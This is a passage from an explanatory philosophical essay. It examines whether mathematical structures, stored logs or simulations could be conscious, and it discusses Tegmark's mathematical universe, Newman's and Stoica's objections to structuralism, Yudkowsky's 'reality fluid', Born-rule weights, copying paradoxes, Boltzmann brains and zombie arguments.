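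The third row doesn't remove the need for causes either. Ada's log needs no key, and reading its last page takes no longer than reading its first, so a limit on length and time alone would not exclude it. Aaronson's test does exclude the log, because the log can't help with a new question. But the test would count the idle copies of Klara in Olympia's favour, which leaves open Maudlin's question about how they could affect a toothache.

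## Could a mathematical structure be conscious with nothing running it?

Somebody might look for Ada in a brain, a computer, a rock or an encrypted memory, which are all physical things. In her sixth form, nothing physical is left, only the functions $f$ and $g$. Moravec thought that such a mind would still have experiences, and the cosmologist Max Tegmark reaches a similar view from physics. If Tegmark is right, our world is a mathematical structure that nothing runs, and the living Ada and her headache are part of it.

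### From an independent world to a mathematical one

Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, starts from the assumption that a physical reality exists completely independently of human beings. The argument then goes:

1. A complete description of that reality has to make sense to aliens or future supercomputers that share none of our concepts. So it can't rely on words like "particle" or "observation", which Tegmark calls baggage.
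2. Without the baggage, a description contains only items with no character of their own and the relations between them. That is a mathematical structure.
3. If two structures match item for item and relation for relation, they are the same structure.
4. So a world that matches a mathematical structure completely is that structure.

One of Tegmark's examples has two items and a rule for combining them:

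| Combine | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Even and odd numbers follow this table when we add them, if 0 stands for even and 1 for odd. A light switch follows it too, if 0 means leaving the switch alone and 1 means flipping it, because two flips cancel out.

One could object that only the switch turns on a lamp, even though it shares a structure with the even and odd numbers. Tegmark can answer that the switch has further relations, to wires and bulbs, and that no difference will remain once we include them all. Someone could still say that the world is made of stuff that has this structure and other properties too. Tegmark replies that this idea would make Karl Popper, who wanted scientific claims to be testable, "turn in his grave", because the extra properties would have no observable effects.

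That reply is more convincing for planets than for headaches, because a person with a headache does seem to observe something, and whether a list of relations can include it is the hard problem again. It also isn't clear that being concrete is a specifically human concept, since aliens might well distinguish a planet from the equations for it. So one can accept that reality is independent of humans and still doubt that a description without baggage captures all of it.

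Tegmark also argues that the hypothesis explains why mathematics is so useful in physics and predicts that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities. McKenzie (2016), in *Some remarks on the mathematical structure of the multiverse*, is sympathetic to the hypothesis but finds it hard to think of an experiment that could falsify this prediction. If a system such as the weather looked irregular, physicists would search for regularity at a deeper level.

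If our world is one mathematical structure among many, it would be odd for this one to exist physically while the others don't. Tegmark therefore proposes that they all exist physically, and compares this with David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours. Stephen Hawking asked what breathes fire into the equations and makes a universe for them to describe. Tegmark answers that nothing needs to, because the structure already is a universe.

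### Why nobody has to run it

A mathematical structure doesn't change, so Tegmark compares a world's history to an entire videotape. From outside time, two particles orbiting each other are like two strands of spaghetti wound into a double helix. An observer is a much thicker and more tangled bundle, and from inside it time seems to pass.

People who discuss simulated universes often assume that each step of the computer produces the next moment of simulated time. Tegmark thinks this is a mistake, partly because relativity has no single clock for the whole universe. He argues that the computer could instead store the complete history, as the log does for Ada, and the simulated inhabitants would feel just as real.

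Storing the whole log is unnecessary, because the laws of physics make the starting data and the equations enough, as on the disk in the drawer. Tegmark thinks a description of our universe, with all its quantum branches, would probably fit on one memory stick, and he finds it absurd that the stick's existence could affect whether that universe is real. On this view, the stick is unnecessary too, which leaves only the function.

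The move to the log is open to the earlier objection that its states don't cause one another, even if all of history exists at once. But that objection doesn't apply to the function $f$, which determines how Ada would have continued from any state. All it lacks is a process that goes through the states. Tegmark can say that a living brain doesn't go through anything either, because it too is a fixed pattern in spacetime. Anyone who thinks running matters therefore has to explain what running is without appealing to the flow of time, perhaps as dependence between concrete events.

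McKenzie illustrates Tegmark's idea with two ants in the Game of Life. The whole history of a grid is a fixed three-dimensional pattern, with two dimensions for space and one for time. McKenzie says we display it frame by frame only for our own convenience.

People have built universal computers inside the Game of Life, and the one McKenzie uses is about 1,500 cells wide. An imagined creature, Ant-1, lives beside it. Ant-1 has its own computer and can model its surroundings and, roughly, itself. The big computer runs a second Game of Life with a similar creature, Ant-2. We can watch Ant-1 on the screen, but nobody has programmed the screen to show Ant-2. McKenzie points out that Ant-1 is just a mathematical structure, even though it might look down on Ant-2 for being one.

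The example makes a good case that being on a screen doesn't matter. It doesn't show that running is unnecessary, because both ants are being run. The electronic computer runs the first game, and a computer within that game runs the second. If the electronic computer were switched off, both would stop. To test Tegmark's claim, we would need an Ant-3 whose starting grid nobody has entered into a machine. McKenzie would say that Ant-3 exists as a pattern as the others do, but the example was supposed to help us decide whether such a pattern is enough for awareness.

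### Only computable worlds

Tegmark suspects that some structures are too poorly defined to exist. Suppose a world contained a relation that holds for a number $n$ if two primes above $n$ differ by two. A program could search for such a pair and stop when it found one, but if there were none, it would search forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no general method can determine in advance which programs will stop.

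Tegmark's Computable Universe Hypothesis therefore admits only structures in which a computer could work out every relation in a finite number of steps. He proposed this restriction partly to address the worry that Kurt Gödel's theorems about unprovable statements would leave a mathematical universe incomplete or inconsistent. Because the relations only have to be computable, the structure still doesn't need a computer to run it. Ada qualifies because a computer can apply $f$ to any of her states. A world with Time-Turners might qualify too, although Yudkowsky's restriction to causal universes would exclude it.

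Tegmark's rule excludes nearly all current theories of physics as they stand, because they use continuous quantities. A single continuous quantity can take infinitely many digits to specify, and a computer can't read such a number in full.

### A program that runs everything

Marchal, who used the film of a dreaming circuit to argue against tying experience to physical activity, starts from computation in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (2004). Marchal assumes that there is some level of detail at which a digital replacement for your brain and body would leave your experience unchanged. Marchal also assumes that all universal computers can carry out the same computations, and that facts of arithmetic, including whether a given program stops, hold independently of people and of any physical universe.

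The universal dovetailer has to alternate between programs, because a program that never stopped would otherwise block all those after it. In a simple version, it runs one step of program 1, then one step each of programs 1 and 2, then one step each of programs 1, 2 and 3. After 100 rounds, program 1 has had 100 steps and program 60 has had 41. The dovetailer eventually runs every step of every program.

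Marchal then asks what a person should expect in such a world. Suppose a machine in Brussels scans and destroys a traveller, and other machines rebuild the traveller in both Washington and Moscow. Each copy writes only one city in its diary. Before the scan, the traveller can't know which city that will be, and Marchal finds it reasonable to give each city a probability of one half. The traveller wouldn't notice a delay, so waiting a year to build the Moscow copy shouldn't change the odds. Building one of the copies inside a good enough simulation shouldn't change them either.

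Now suppose that a dovetailer runs forever somewhere in the universe. It produces your present state infinitely many times, with many different continuations. What you should expect when you drop a pen depends on all of those continuations, just as the traveller's expectation depended on both cities. Marchal therefore concludes that we have to derive the laws of physics from the dovetailer's computations, instead of simply adding those laws as a further fact. We would do this by finding how much weight each kind of continuation has. Physics would then be a branch of the psychology of machines, and ultimately of arithmetic.

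The universe may be too small to run a dovetailer, but Marchal uses the film argument to remove the need for a physical one. The assumption about arithmetic is too weak for this, though. Even without any machine, it may be true that a certain program reaches $s_{500}$ after 500 steps. But that is a truth about what would happen if something ran the program, and an opponent can accept it while denying that Ada's headache has happened. The proposed derivation of physics also still lacks the weights, and without them it gives us no reason to expect the pen to fall rather than hover.

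### A world that simulates itself

Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a universe could simulate itself if it changes in a computable way and contains a computer that can run any program, with memory that can always grow. For any future time, the computer could start with a program that would eventually output the state of the whole universe at that time, including the computer's own state.

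This seems to require a computer that simulates itself simulating itself, without end. A delay avoids the problem. If the chosen time is an hour from now, the computer could record the state of everything around it and spend the hour just counting. It could then determine its own state at the end of the hour and work out what the rest of the universe had been doing. Its answer would be late but correct. Wolpert considers this close to cheating and describes another version in which the computer keeps calculating throughout. The general proof uses a theorem by Stephen Kleene that, roughly, lets a program use its own complete text.

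Wolpert doesn't assume that our universe meets the conditions. If it did, there could be two identical instances of us, one outside the computer and one inside. We would have no way to test which we were, and Wolpert considers it meaningless to ask which is really us.

It doesn't follow that both instances have experiences. Wolpert's framework doesn't distinguish real universes from simulated ones. Its basic definition of a simulation requires only the right state at the chosen time, so a shortcut like the djinn's would count. The inner universe still needs a computer, so the result doesn't directly support the idea that a structure could be conscious with nothing running it. The result does make it harder to believe that people could tell from the inside that their world was the original.

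### Three cups in order

All these proposals assume that having a certain structure is a substantial fact about something. The mathematician Max Newman challenged that assumption in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell had argued that all we know of the physical world is its structure, and Newman objected that any collection with enough members can have any structure we like.

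Put a blue, a white and a green cup on a table, and suppose you learn only that some relation puts them in order. One such relation is the list

$$(\text{blue}, \text{white}),\quad (\text{white}, \text{green}),\quad (\text{blue}, \text{green}).$$

In mathematics a relation can be just a list of pairs, such as one that puts the blue cup before the white and the white before the green. Making the list doesn't require moving or weighing the cups. There are nine possible pairs, counting each cup with itself, and so $2^9 = 512$ possible relations, of which six put the cups in order. The same is true of any three objects, so from the fact that such a relation exists, you learn only how many cups there are.

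You would learn more if told that the blue cup is heavier than the white one and the white one heavier than the green. But that description names a particular relation, weight, so it goes beyond structure.

The same method would put Ada's headache in a pebble. Her 86 billion neurons, at a thousand steps a second, go through about $9 \times 10^{17}$ individual states between nine o'clock and noon. A one-gram pebble contains more than $10^{22}$ atoms, so we can assign a different atom to each state and list which atoms go together to match every connection between the states. Putnam's rock had to change over time, but the pebble has the structure of Ada's whole morning while it lies still.

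Russell's defenders have replied that we can learn more from structure than Newman allowed. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) argues that Newman's charge of triviality fails to show that structural claims are uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some suitable relations exist, and then we do know only how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations that actually hold between the objects, which tells us a great deal even if we don't know which object is which.

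The second reading works for the cups if something makes weight a real relation and the list an invented one. A physicalist can say that weight affects what the cups do. This is harder for Tegmark, who wants to describe the world using only relations. He could say that the pebble is irrelevant because Ada's structure exists by itself, but observers in his theory are parts of larger structures, so he still needs a rule for which parts count. If any list of pairs can pick out a part, our universe contains Ada in every pebble. Allowing only simple lists brings back the limit on how hard a mind may be to read.

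### The apple in the next room

The physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica argues that the structural view fails for another reason. He says that if structure were enough for a mind, people would know nothing about the world around them. *Asking physics about physicalism, zombies, and consciousness* (Stoica 2023) gives a short version of the proof, and *Are observers reducible to structures?* (Stoica 2024) gives a more detailed one.

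In quantum mechanics, the state of the world is an arrow $\psi$ in an abstract space with a huge number of dimensions. To describe it we need a basis, which is a set of axes. A town 3 km east and 4 km north of you has the coordinates 3 and 4, but if you turn the axes so that one points at the town, the coordinates become 5 and 0, even though the town hasn't moved. In the same way, the state of the world can look very different in a different basis.

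Stoica assumes that:

- systems with the same structure and dynamics are equally conscious;
- every basis in which the laws of physics take the same form is as good as any other;
- no such basis gets more weight than another when we ask which observer we might be.

Suppose Ada remembers a red apple on the table in the next room, and the apple is in fact red. The proof has three steps.

1. There is another possible state $\psi'$ in which Ada's brain is exactly the same but the apple is green. Some change of basis $S$ connects the two, so that $\psi' = S\psi$. If we describe the actual world with suitably changed axes, it therefore looks like the world with the green apple.
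2. We can choose states for which $S$ also preserves the laws. In symbols, $SH = HS$, where $H$ is the Hamiltonian. So the new description contains a duplicate of Ada, under the same laws, who remembers a red apple and lives next door to a green one.
3. If all the alternatives have equal weight, the probability that such a duplicate's memory is right is no better than chance.

If there were ten equally likely colours, Ada would be right about one time in ten. But people usually find the apple they remember. Stoica concludes that almost all of the duplicates are zombies, and that something beyond structure makes the others conscious. Stoica lists Tegmark's hypothesis, functionalism and the computational theory of mind among the views this refutes, and extends the result to classical physics.

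Many physicists would reply that some bases are privileged. Positions in space seem special, for example, because the forces between particles depend on how far apart they are. Stoica (2025), in *What makes you an observer?*, answers with a simple Hamiltonian for particles with positions $x_j$, momenta $p_j$ and masses $m_j$:

$$H = \sum_j \frac{p_j^2}{2m_j} + \sum_{j \ne k} V_{jk}(|x_j - x_k|).$$

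If $S$ preserves $H$, we can replace every $x_j$ with $x'_j = S x_j S^{\dagger}$, where $S^{\dagger}$ undoes $S$, and do the same with the momenta. The formula for $H$ keeps the same form. Forces now depend on distances between the new "positions", so that dependence can't be what makes the old ones special.

Stoica argues that adding more structure, such as the point particles in some versions of quantum mechanics, would not solve the problem, because the enlarged theory would have symmetries of its own. The universe's unusually orderly beginning doesn't help either, because the same state looks disorderly in another basis. Choosing the simplest basis is similarly difficult, because however complicated the new positions are as functions of the old ones, the old ones are just as complicated as functions of the new.

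These answers are strong against anyone who wants structure to pick out the right basis, but weaker against someone who takes it as a basic fact that particles have positions. Stoica argues that the alternatives exist as surely as the originals, much as five apples exist if there are two apples and another three. But counting the five doesn't add any fruit. If positions are basic, the new basis is likewise another description of one Ada and one apple, and there is no second Ada to be mistaken. This reply concedes that structure isn't everything, but not that the missing ingredient is sentience, because facts about position could fill that role instead.

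Tegmark can't make this reply without giving up the idea that there is nothing but structure. He would do better to challenge the equal weighting in the third step. A change of basis that preserves the laws also preserves how much of each energy a state contains, so it can't turn the actual world into every imaginable one. Among the worlds it can reach, red apples might still be the most common. Stoica also works in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and no probability can be spread evenly over all its directions. Wolpert makes a similar point about computable universes, which are as numerous as the whole numbers and so can't all be equally likely.

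But some unequal weighting would have to replace it, and Tegmark needs one even without Stoica's theorem. If every computable structure exists, some of them contain a woman with exactly Ada's memories who goes to the next room and finds a green apple there, or finds that the room doesn't exist.

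## What is "reality fluid" and what was it meant to explain?

Tegmark needs some worlds to count for more than others. Several puzzles about probability also seem to call for a quantity that makes some worlds or experiences more real than others, and so more likely to be what a person observes. Yudkowsky calls this quantity "magical reality fluid". He chose a silly name on purpose, because he was confused about the subject and didn't want to mistake a label for an explanation.

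The term is best known from *Mixed Reference*, an essay Yudkowsky published in December 2012, six days after *Causal Universes*. Some people on LessWrong already talked about reality fluid. An earlier post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, gives it as another name for the view that probabilities measure how real each possible world is. *Mixed Reference* added a reason to be unhappy with the idea.

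### Physics, logic and nothing else

If a table has two apples in one pile and three in another, it is true that the sizes of the piles multiply to six. But there are only five apples on the table, and no law of physics contains the six. Pure mathematics doesn't make the statement true either, because eating an apple would make it false. Its truth depends on both the apples, which determine the two numbers, and the axioms of arithmetic, which determine their product.

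Yudkowsky's Great Reductionist Thesis is that every meaningful statement will eventually turn out to be a mixture of physics and logic. The Great Reductionist Project is to show this for one kind of statement after another.

Counterfactuals look like an exception. Most people would agree that if Lee Harvey Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, nobody else would have, but we can't check this against a universe where Oswald didn't shoot. Yudkowsky starts from a causal model of the actual world, in which no second gunman was waiting. If we remove Oswald's shot from the model and work out what follows, Kennedy lives. Physical facts make the model true, and the conclusion follows by logic, so the other universe doesn't have to exist. The same method gives meaning to the claim that Ada would have answered differently if her friend had offered juice, but it doesn't answer Maudlin's question about how such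 facts could affect a headache.

If degrees of realness were fundamental, we could neither work them out from the particles nor prove them from axioms. A full account of the world would then need a separate law about how real everything is, in addition to physics and logic. Yudkowsky objects to treating experiences as fundamental for the same reason.

A reader asked why two ingredients are fine and three aren't. Yudkowsky replied that we might get down to one, and that his own picture of the world still had reality fluid in it. He argued that physics and logic are crisp and that the proposed third ingredients aren't. Another reader suggested that he would have more luck making the third one crisp than getting rid of it. That seems fair, because physicists already have an exact rule for quantum mechanics.

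### Why square the numbers?

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the world. Each branch has an amplitude. Suppose a measurement has two possible results, "up" with amplitude 0.6 and "down" with amplitude 0.8. The Born rule gives the probabilities as the squares:

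$$0.6^2 = 0.36, \qquad 0.8^2 = 0.64.$$

So a physicist should expect "up" 36% of the time and "down" 64% of the time. But there are two branches, with a physicist in each, and counting branches gives 50% for each result.

Experiments clearly favour the squares. After 1,000 such measurements, about 99.9% of the branches contain a record of between 450 and 550 "downs", but physicists who run the experiment find about 640. The Born rule gives that 99.9% of branches a combined weight of less than one in a hundred million.

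One could add the Born rule to physics as a basic law about which branches are most real. Yudkowsky objects that such a law could as easily have used an exponent of 1.99999 as 2.

The square is less arbitrary than that, however. Suppose that whenever the result is "down", the physicist measures a second particle with the same two amplitudes. The "down" branch then splits in two, with amplitudes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This shouldn't affect the chance that the first result was "up":

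| Weight of a branch | Chance of "up" before the second measurement | Chance of "up" after it |
|---|---|---|
| Every branch counts the same | 50% | 33% |
| Amplitude | 43% | 35% |
| Amplitude squared | 36% | 36% |

Among rules that raise the amplitude to some power, only squaring keeps the chance of the first outcome the same however the branches split later. But this argument assumes that branches have weights and that people should expect outcomes in proportion to those weights, which is what needs explaining.

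The philosopher Huw Price separates two objections to the many-worlds view: that probability makes no sense if every result happens, and that nothing explains why the probabilities should follow the Born rule. The physicist David Deutsch tried to answer both by arguing that, under reasonable assumptions, a rational person in such a world must have the expectations the Born rule gives. David Wallace developed the argument and stressed that it treats all the results as equally real. If it works, quantum mechanics doesn't need reality fluid, because the Born rule follows from the rules of rational choice. But the argument is disputed. In a doctoral thesis, Randall (2014) judged the existing derivations of the Born rule unsuccessful or only partly successful.

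### How to win the lottery

Unlike quantum branches, copies of a person on ordinary computers don't come with amplitudes. In *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), Yudkowsky asks whether someone who runs on three processors has three times as much experience as someone who runs on one. If so, people could raise their subjective chance of winning the lottery by arranging to be copied many times if they won.

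Suppose Ada runs on a computer and buys a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance. A quantum event picks the winner, so an Ada wins in some branch. She pauses herself before the draw. If she wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of her, wakes them for ten seconds to see the result, and merges them into one again. If she loses, a single Ada wakes up. If every copy counts equally, her chance of seeing a win is

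$$\frac{10^{-9} \times 10^{12}}{10^{-9} \times 10^{12} + 1 - 10^{-9}} \approx \frac{1000}{1001} \approx 99.9\%.$$

She can be almost certain of seeing herself win, though she has done nothing to the lottery and her friend should still expect her to lose.

When Yudkowsky described the problem to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Bostrom suggested that Ada should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. But an Ada who has won stays a winner, so these expectations break the ordinary rules of probability. She could instead deny that there is any fact about what she will experience next, and say only that there will be various later people, some very like her. Yudkowsky finds this hard to accept, because it would mean a perfectly selfish person could jump off a cliff without worrying about who hits the ground.

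Saying that identical copies add nothing doesn't help much either. Each of the trillion Adas could see a slightly different picture and forget it before the merger, so they wouldn't be identical for ten seconds.

Quantum branching avoids this problem. If the winning branch splits into a trillion, the pieces still have a total weight of one in a billion, and merging them doesn't change that. If copies on a computer also shared a fixed amount of reality fluid, their shares would depend on the order of copying. If someone copies Ada and then copies one of the two Adas, the three have shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter. If someone makes all three at once, each has a third. It is hard to see why three computers doing exactly the same thing should count differently because of the order of copying.

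Armstrong (2011) treats cases like these as decision problems. In his anthropic decision theory, agents consider how their choices correlate with those of their copies. He claims only that agents can gain by following the theory, not that it is ideal.

That still leaves open what an agent should want. A commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* imagines that someone is going to torture you in an hour. If you made 99 copies of yourself that will escape it, your chance of experiencing the torture would seem to be 1%, but the same amount of torture would still take place.

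### Why isn't everything chaos?

Egan argues that if every arrangement of the dust that contained lasting observers were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in lawful worlds by billions to one.

A rough count suggests that billions is far too low. Suppose 1,000 bits describe the things in Ada's kitchen that don't affect whether she survives the next second. If the laws of physics allow only one setting of those bits, there are about $10^{301}$ other settings in which she also survives. If all of them are real and she is equally likely to be in any of them, she has no reason to expect the kettle to stay on the stove.

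Boltzmann brains raise a similar problem within ordinary physics. Particles moving at random will very occasionally form a complete brain that has false memories of a whole life and soon falls apart. In a universe that is large enough or lasts long enough, brains with exactly Ada's present memories might form this way far more often than they grow in people. If all these brains count equally, she is probably one of the randomly formed ones and should expect her experiences to fall apart in the next instant.

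Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that every proposed solution he had seen using only physics and logic seemed to have this consequence. If talk about degrees of realness is nonsense, he saw no way to say that lawful copies of him are more common than Boltzmann copies.

Someone who thinks a mind's states must cause one another can dismiss the dust, because its states don't. The same objection doesn't rule out Boltzmann brains, which are physical objects. If one lasts long enough for a thought, its states cause one another as Ada's do.

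The idea that Ada is a Boltzmann brain partly undermines itself. She believes in a vast, old universe because she remembers learning some physics, but if she is a Boltzmann brain, those memories are accidents and no guide to how the universe works. This is a good reason not to believe it, but it doesn't show that lawful copies of her outnumber the others. The universe may also not last long enough to produce many such brains, which is a question for cosmologists.

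### Odds, and a use for the fluid

In the comments below *Mixed Reference*, Yudkowsky gave the Great Reductionist Project about a 50% chance of working. Getting down to a single ingredient would count as success, and needing reality fluid as failure. He gave a 95% chance that reduction would be right "on the next occasion" for reality fluid and the puzzles about copies, and more than 99% for things that confused him less.

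These numbers can be consistent, because the project succeeds only if reduction works in every case. Suppose reduction has worked in all 300 cases so far. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to extrapolate from a run of successes, the chance that it works in the next case is 301/302, or 99.7%. But the chance that it works in all of the next 700 cases is 301/1001, or only about 30%. Yudkowsky didn't get his figures from a calculation like this, so we can learn little from them beyond how confident he was.

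Yudkowsky used reality fluid in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). A stranger in an alley claims to have power over a huge simulation and offers to save $N$ people in it for five dollars. However unlikely the story is, a large enough $N$ seems to make paying worthwhile. Yudkowsky borrows a reply from the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that very few people can decide the fate of $N$ others, so the probability that you are one of them should shrink in proportion to $1/N$. The expected number of lives saved then stays about the same however many the stranger promises.

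Yudkowsky asks what reality would have to be like for this rule to be true and not just convenient. His best suggestion is Tegmark's collection of all mathematical worlds. Worlds with shorter programs get more reality fluid, and each world divides its fluid among the causal events inside it. If a world gets 1/8 of the total and contains 1,000 events, each event gets 1/8,000. Larger worlds spread their fluid more thinly, so the total can add up to 1. He describes the proposal as weak even by his standards and expects someone to find holes in it.

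Boltzmann brains, which form by accident, seem to be one gap in the proposal. If every event in a world gets an equal share of reality fluid, an accidental brain gets about as much as one that grew, so accidental brains still outweigh ordinary ones if there are enough of them. The proposal also doesn't support the view that described minds have no experiences. Ada and her kitchen follow from a program, so they would get some reality fluid as a small world of their own, whether or not anybody ran the program.

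### One fluid, several or none

Saying that lawful worlds contain more reality fluid just restates that we should expect lawful worlds, and Yudkowsky would agree that this explains nothing. Still, scientists have sometimes made progress with a mysterious fluid. In *Reductive Reference*, Yudkowsky mentions that Sadi Carnot formulated a forerunner of the second law of thermodynamics while thinking of heat as a fluid called caloric. Physicists later reduced heat to the motion of particles. But caloric came with rules, such as flowing from hot things to cold ones, which made it testable, while reality fluid has a precise rule only for quantum branches.

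The puzzles may not share an answer. Deutsch's argument depends on features of quantum mechanics that a room full of computers lacks. The puzzle about copying may need a new theory of decisions, and the answer to the one about Boltzmann brains may depend on how long the universe lasts. The lottery case gives some reason to expect separate answers, because the total weight stays the same when a quantum branch splits but seems to grow when Ada's computer makes more copies.

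Dai's post raises a different worry, which is that it seems arbitrary for some worlds to be more real than others. Before we have observed anything, we know nothing about whatever process distributes the fluid, so it is unclear how we could choose the right weights.

Perhaps the weights are only a prior, which is a set of probabilities that someone starts with before seeing any evidence. The LessWrong post *Probabilities are not the right concept* says that a 10% chance of rain tomorrow doesn't refer to any tangible fact about the world. In the same way, giving chaotic worlds a low weight might describe a sensible reasoner and not the worlds. (On another view, which *what does probability really mean* reports as popular on LessWrong, the weights express how much we care about each world.)

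An example shows what is at stake. Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, imagines that only two universes are possible, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. They are identical until an experiment, which gives one result in A and another in B. Before the experiment, someone offers you an even bet that wins you $10 in A and loses you $10 in B. The usual advice is to take it, because

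$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8.$$

Suppose a bet wins you $10 in universe A and loses you $10 in universe B. If only one of the universes is real and you are 90% sure that it is A, this is an ordinary bet. If both are real, one version of you will certainly win and another will certainly lose. We then need a reason why the winner matters nine times as much as the loser, and calling the 0.9 a prior doesn't provide one. So treating measure as a prior works well for people who believe in a single world, but they have the least need for reality fluid. If all the chaotic worlds exist too, nearly everyone who uses a prior that ignores them will make wrong predictions.

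### What would count as a reduction?

A successful reduction would have to derive the Born rule, the one part of this subject that experiments have tested, from physics and logic. It would have to determine what Ada should expect from her lottery trick without implying that she can make herself win or breaking the rules of probability. It would have to give lawful worlds more weight than chaotic ones without assuming this at the start. If it gave the log of Ada's morning less weight than the living Ada, or none, the difference would have to follow from the theory and not from our intuition that a log can't feel anything. Price's first objection would still need an answer, because even exact weights don't explain why people should expect whatever has the most weight.

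A correct theory may not include reality fluid, just as the modern theory of heat doesn't include caloric. But *Mixed Reference* warns that we can't reduce something just by discarding it. Someone who thinks degrees of realness are nonsense still has to explain why Ada is right to expect the kettle to be on the stove the next time she looks.

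## Is being real a hard problem like being conscious?

Realness and experience each might be something beyond physics and logic, and perhaps they are the same thing. A complete description of Ada's world seems to leave open whether any such world exists, much as a complete physical account of her brain seems to leave open whether her head hurts. If these are the same puzzle, then people who say that the Ada in the log feels nothing because she isn't real are only restating the hard problem.

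### What physics seems to leave out

The best-known argument that physics leaves out experience is the zombie argument, which Chalmers used against materialism in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). *Describing zombies*, a short discussion from fourteen years later, gives its steps:

1. There are conscious experiences in our world.
2. A world physically identical to ours, but without those experiences, is logically possible.
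3. So facts about consciousness are further facts, over and above the physical ones.
4. So materialism is false.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Chalmers (2002) supports it in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* by appealing to what we can conceive. Let $P$ stand for all the physical truths and $Q$ for the truth that Ada has a headache. We can apparently conceive of $P \land \neg Q$, a world where Ada's neurons fire as they do here and she reaches for the aspirin but feels nothing. If whatever we can coherently conceive is possible, then $P$ doesn't guarantee $Q$.

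Some materialists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. People could once conceive of water without hydrogen, although water is H₂O and couldn't have been anything else. Chalmers replies that someone who knew all the facts about molecules could work out that water is H₂O. Nobody seems able to work out from the facts about neurons that someone is in pain. Robert Van Gulick has suggested that zombies will stop being conceivable once we have a good explanation of consciousness, in which case the argument only reflects our present ignorance.

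Chalmers's second argument, the structure-and-dynamics argument, tries to show that physics can't provide such an explanation. Physics describes an electron by its mass and charge, and describes these by how the electron moves and affects other things. According to the argument, all physical explanation is like this. It explains how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes, and from such facts we can deduce only more facts of the same kind. But the painfulness of a headache isn't such a fact, so physics can't explain it. Someone who holds the structural view denies that painfulness is a different kind of fact, and says that a headache is just the right structure and dynamics.

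Roelofs discusses a technical problem with this argument in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*. Chalmers counts truths about space as structural, but he also defines spatial words by the experiences that things in space cause. If "square" means roughly "having the property that normally makes people experience squareness", then Ada's table being square already implies something about experience. Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers conclude that Chalmers's premise is trivially false. Roelofs shows that a small change to the premise avoids this, and argues that the change isn't ad hoc. Even without the change, the problem would hardly help physicalists, because the definition of "square" doesn't explain experiences such as headaches.

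### From zombies to unreal worlds

We can build a similar argument about existence. Let $D$ be a complete description of our world, down to the last particle. We can conceive that nothing fits $D$, so our world's existence seems to be a further fact that $D$ leaves out. Immanuel Kant made the related point that a hundred real coins contain no more coins than a hundred possible ones, so being real adds nothing to their description, although it matters greatly to their owner.

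But the two arguments involve different gaps. The zombie argument concerns the gap between physical facts and experience. In a zombie world, neurons exist and fire, and the only question is whether experience comes with them. If nothing fits $D$, there are no neurons either, so the gap is between a description and the physical facts it describes. A physicalist can accept this second gap, because physicalism is the view that the physical facts settle all the others, not that a description of them makes itself true. The gap doesn't imply that minds have a non-physical ingredient, just as the difference between a recipe and a cake doesn't imply that cakes have one.

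The gap is more awkward for Tegmark, who thinks that a world is its mathematical structure. He therefore denies that a structure could fail to exist.

Conscious Entities' *The Hard Problem of physics*, a blog post about the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch, suggests that the aspect of the world that physics misses is "just the reality of things". This would explain why no description of a headache seems to contain the pain. It would also rule out zombies, because a zombie is supposed to be a real duplicate of a person and so would have the missing aspect too.

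The suggestion may be right about descriptions, but it doesn't help us choose between Ada's brain and her log. The log's paper and ink are as real as her neurons. If the brain has a headache and the log doesn't, the reason must be a difference in their properties or in what they do.

### A dispute in the comments

The idea that reality and experience raise the same problem came up in a discussion below Yudkowsky's *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), the follow-up to *Mixed Reference*. The post argues that physics and logic leave enough room for morality. It treats fairness as a mathematical procedure that we apply to a physical situation. If three people find a pie at the same moment, the procedure gives each of them a third, although no atom in the pie is an atom of fairness.

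Yudkowsky adds that logical facts can affect the universe only when some part of it computes them, so Ada's function $f$ can't move a hand towards an aspirin until something runs it. He also says that an exact description on paper of the brain's code for blue wouldn't look blue to its reader. Neither remark settles whether the function or the paper has an experience of its own. The commenters discussed whether experience fits into physics and logic at all.

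One commenter thought that it doesn't, and that we already need at least two kinds of fundamental fact. As evidence, the commenter cited Yudkowsky's own use of "reality fluid". When Yudkowsky wonders whether the people in a non-causal simulation are real, the commenter said, he is trying to ask whether they have experiences without admitting that he cares about experiences.

The other commenter, an eliminativist, denied that anyone has experiences in the philosophers' sense and said "I think that we are zombies". Most of the universe is nothing like a human being, so it would be surprising if the deepest division between kinds of fact separated human-like things from everything else. We also seem able to describe everything except consciousness in impersonal terms, and a world with one kind of fundamental fact is simpler than a world with two.

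The eliminativist knew of no argument against reducing reality fluid that didn't appeal to experience. The first commenter replied that one could define a "Hard Problem of Reality", but that this would really be an indirect way of discussing the hard problem of consciousness. The eliminativist doubted that combining simulations, experience and the Born rule into a single harder problem would help.

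A lifeless world is a problem for both of them. Imagine a universe that contains only two stones circling each other forever. A short book could describe it completely, and we could still ask whether it exists. The stones have no experiences, so that question isn't about experience. The example also gives a reason, without mentioning experience, why we can't infer existence from a description. But this reason concerns only whether something exists. It doesn't show that the weights in the Born rule are irreducible, so the eliminativist may be right about the part of reality fluid that has an exact rule.

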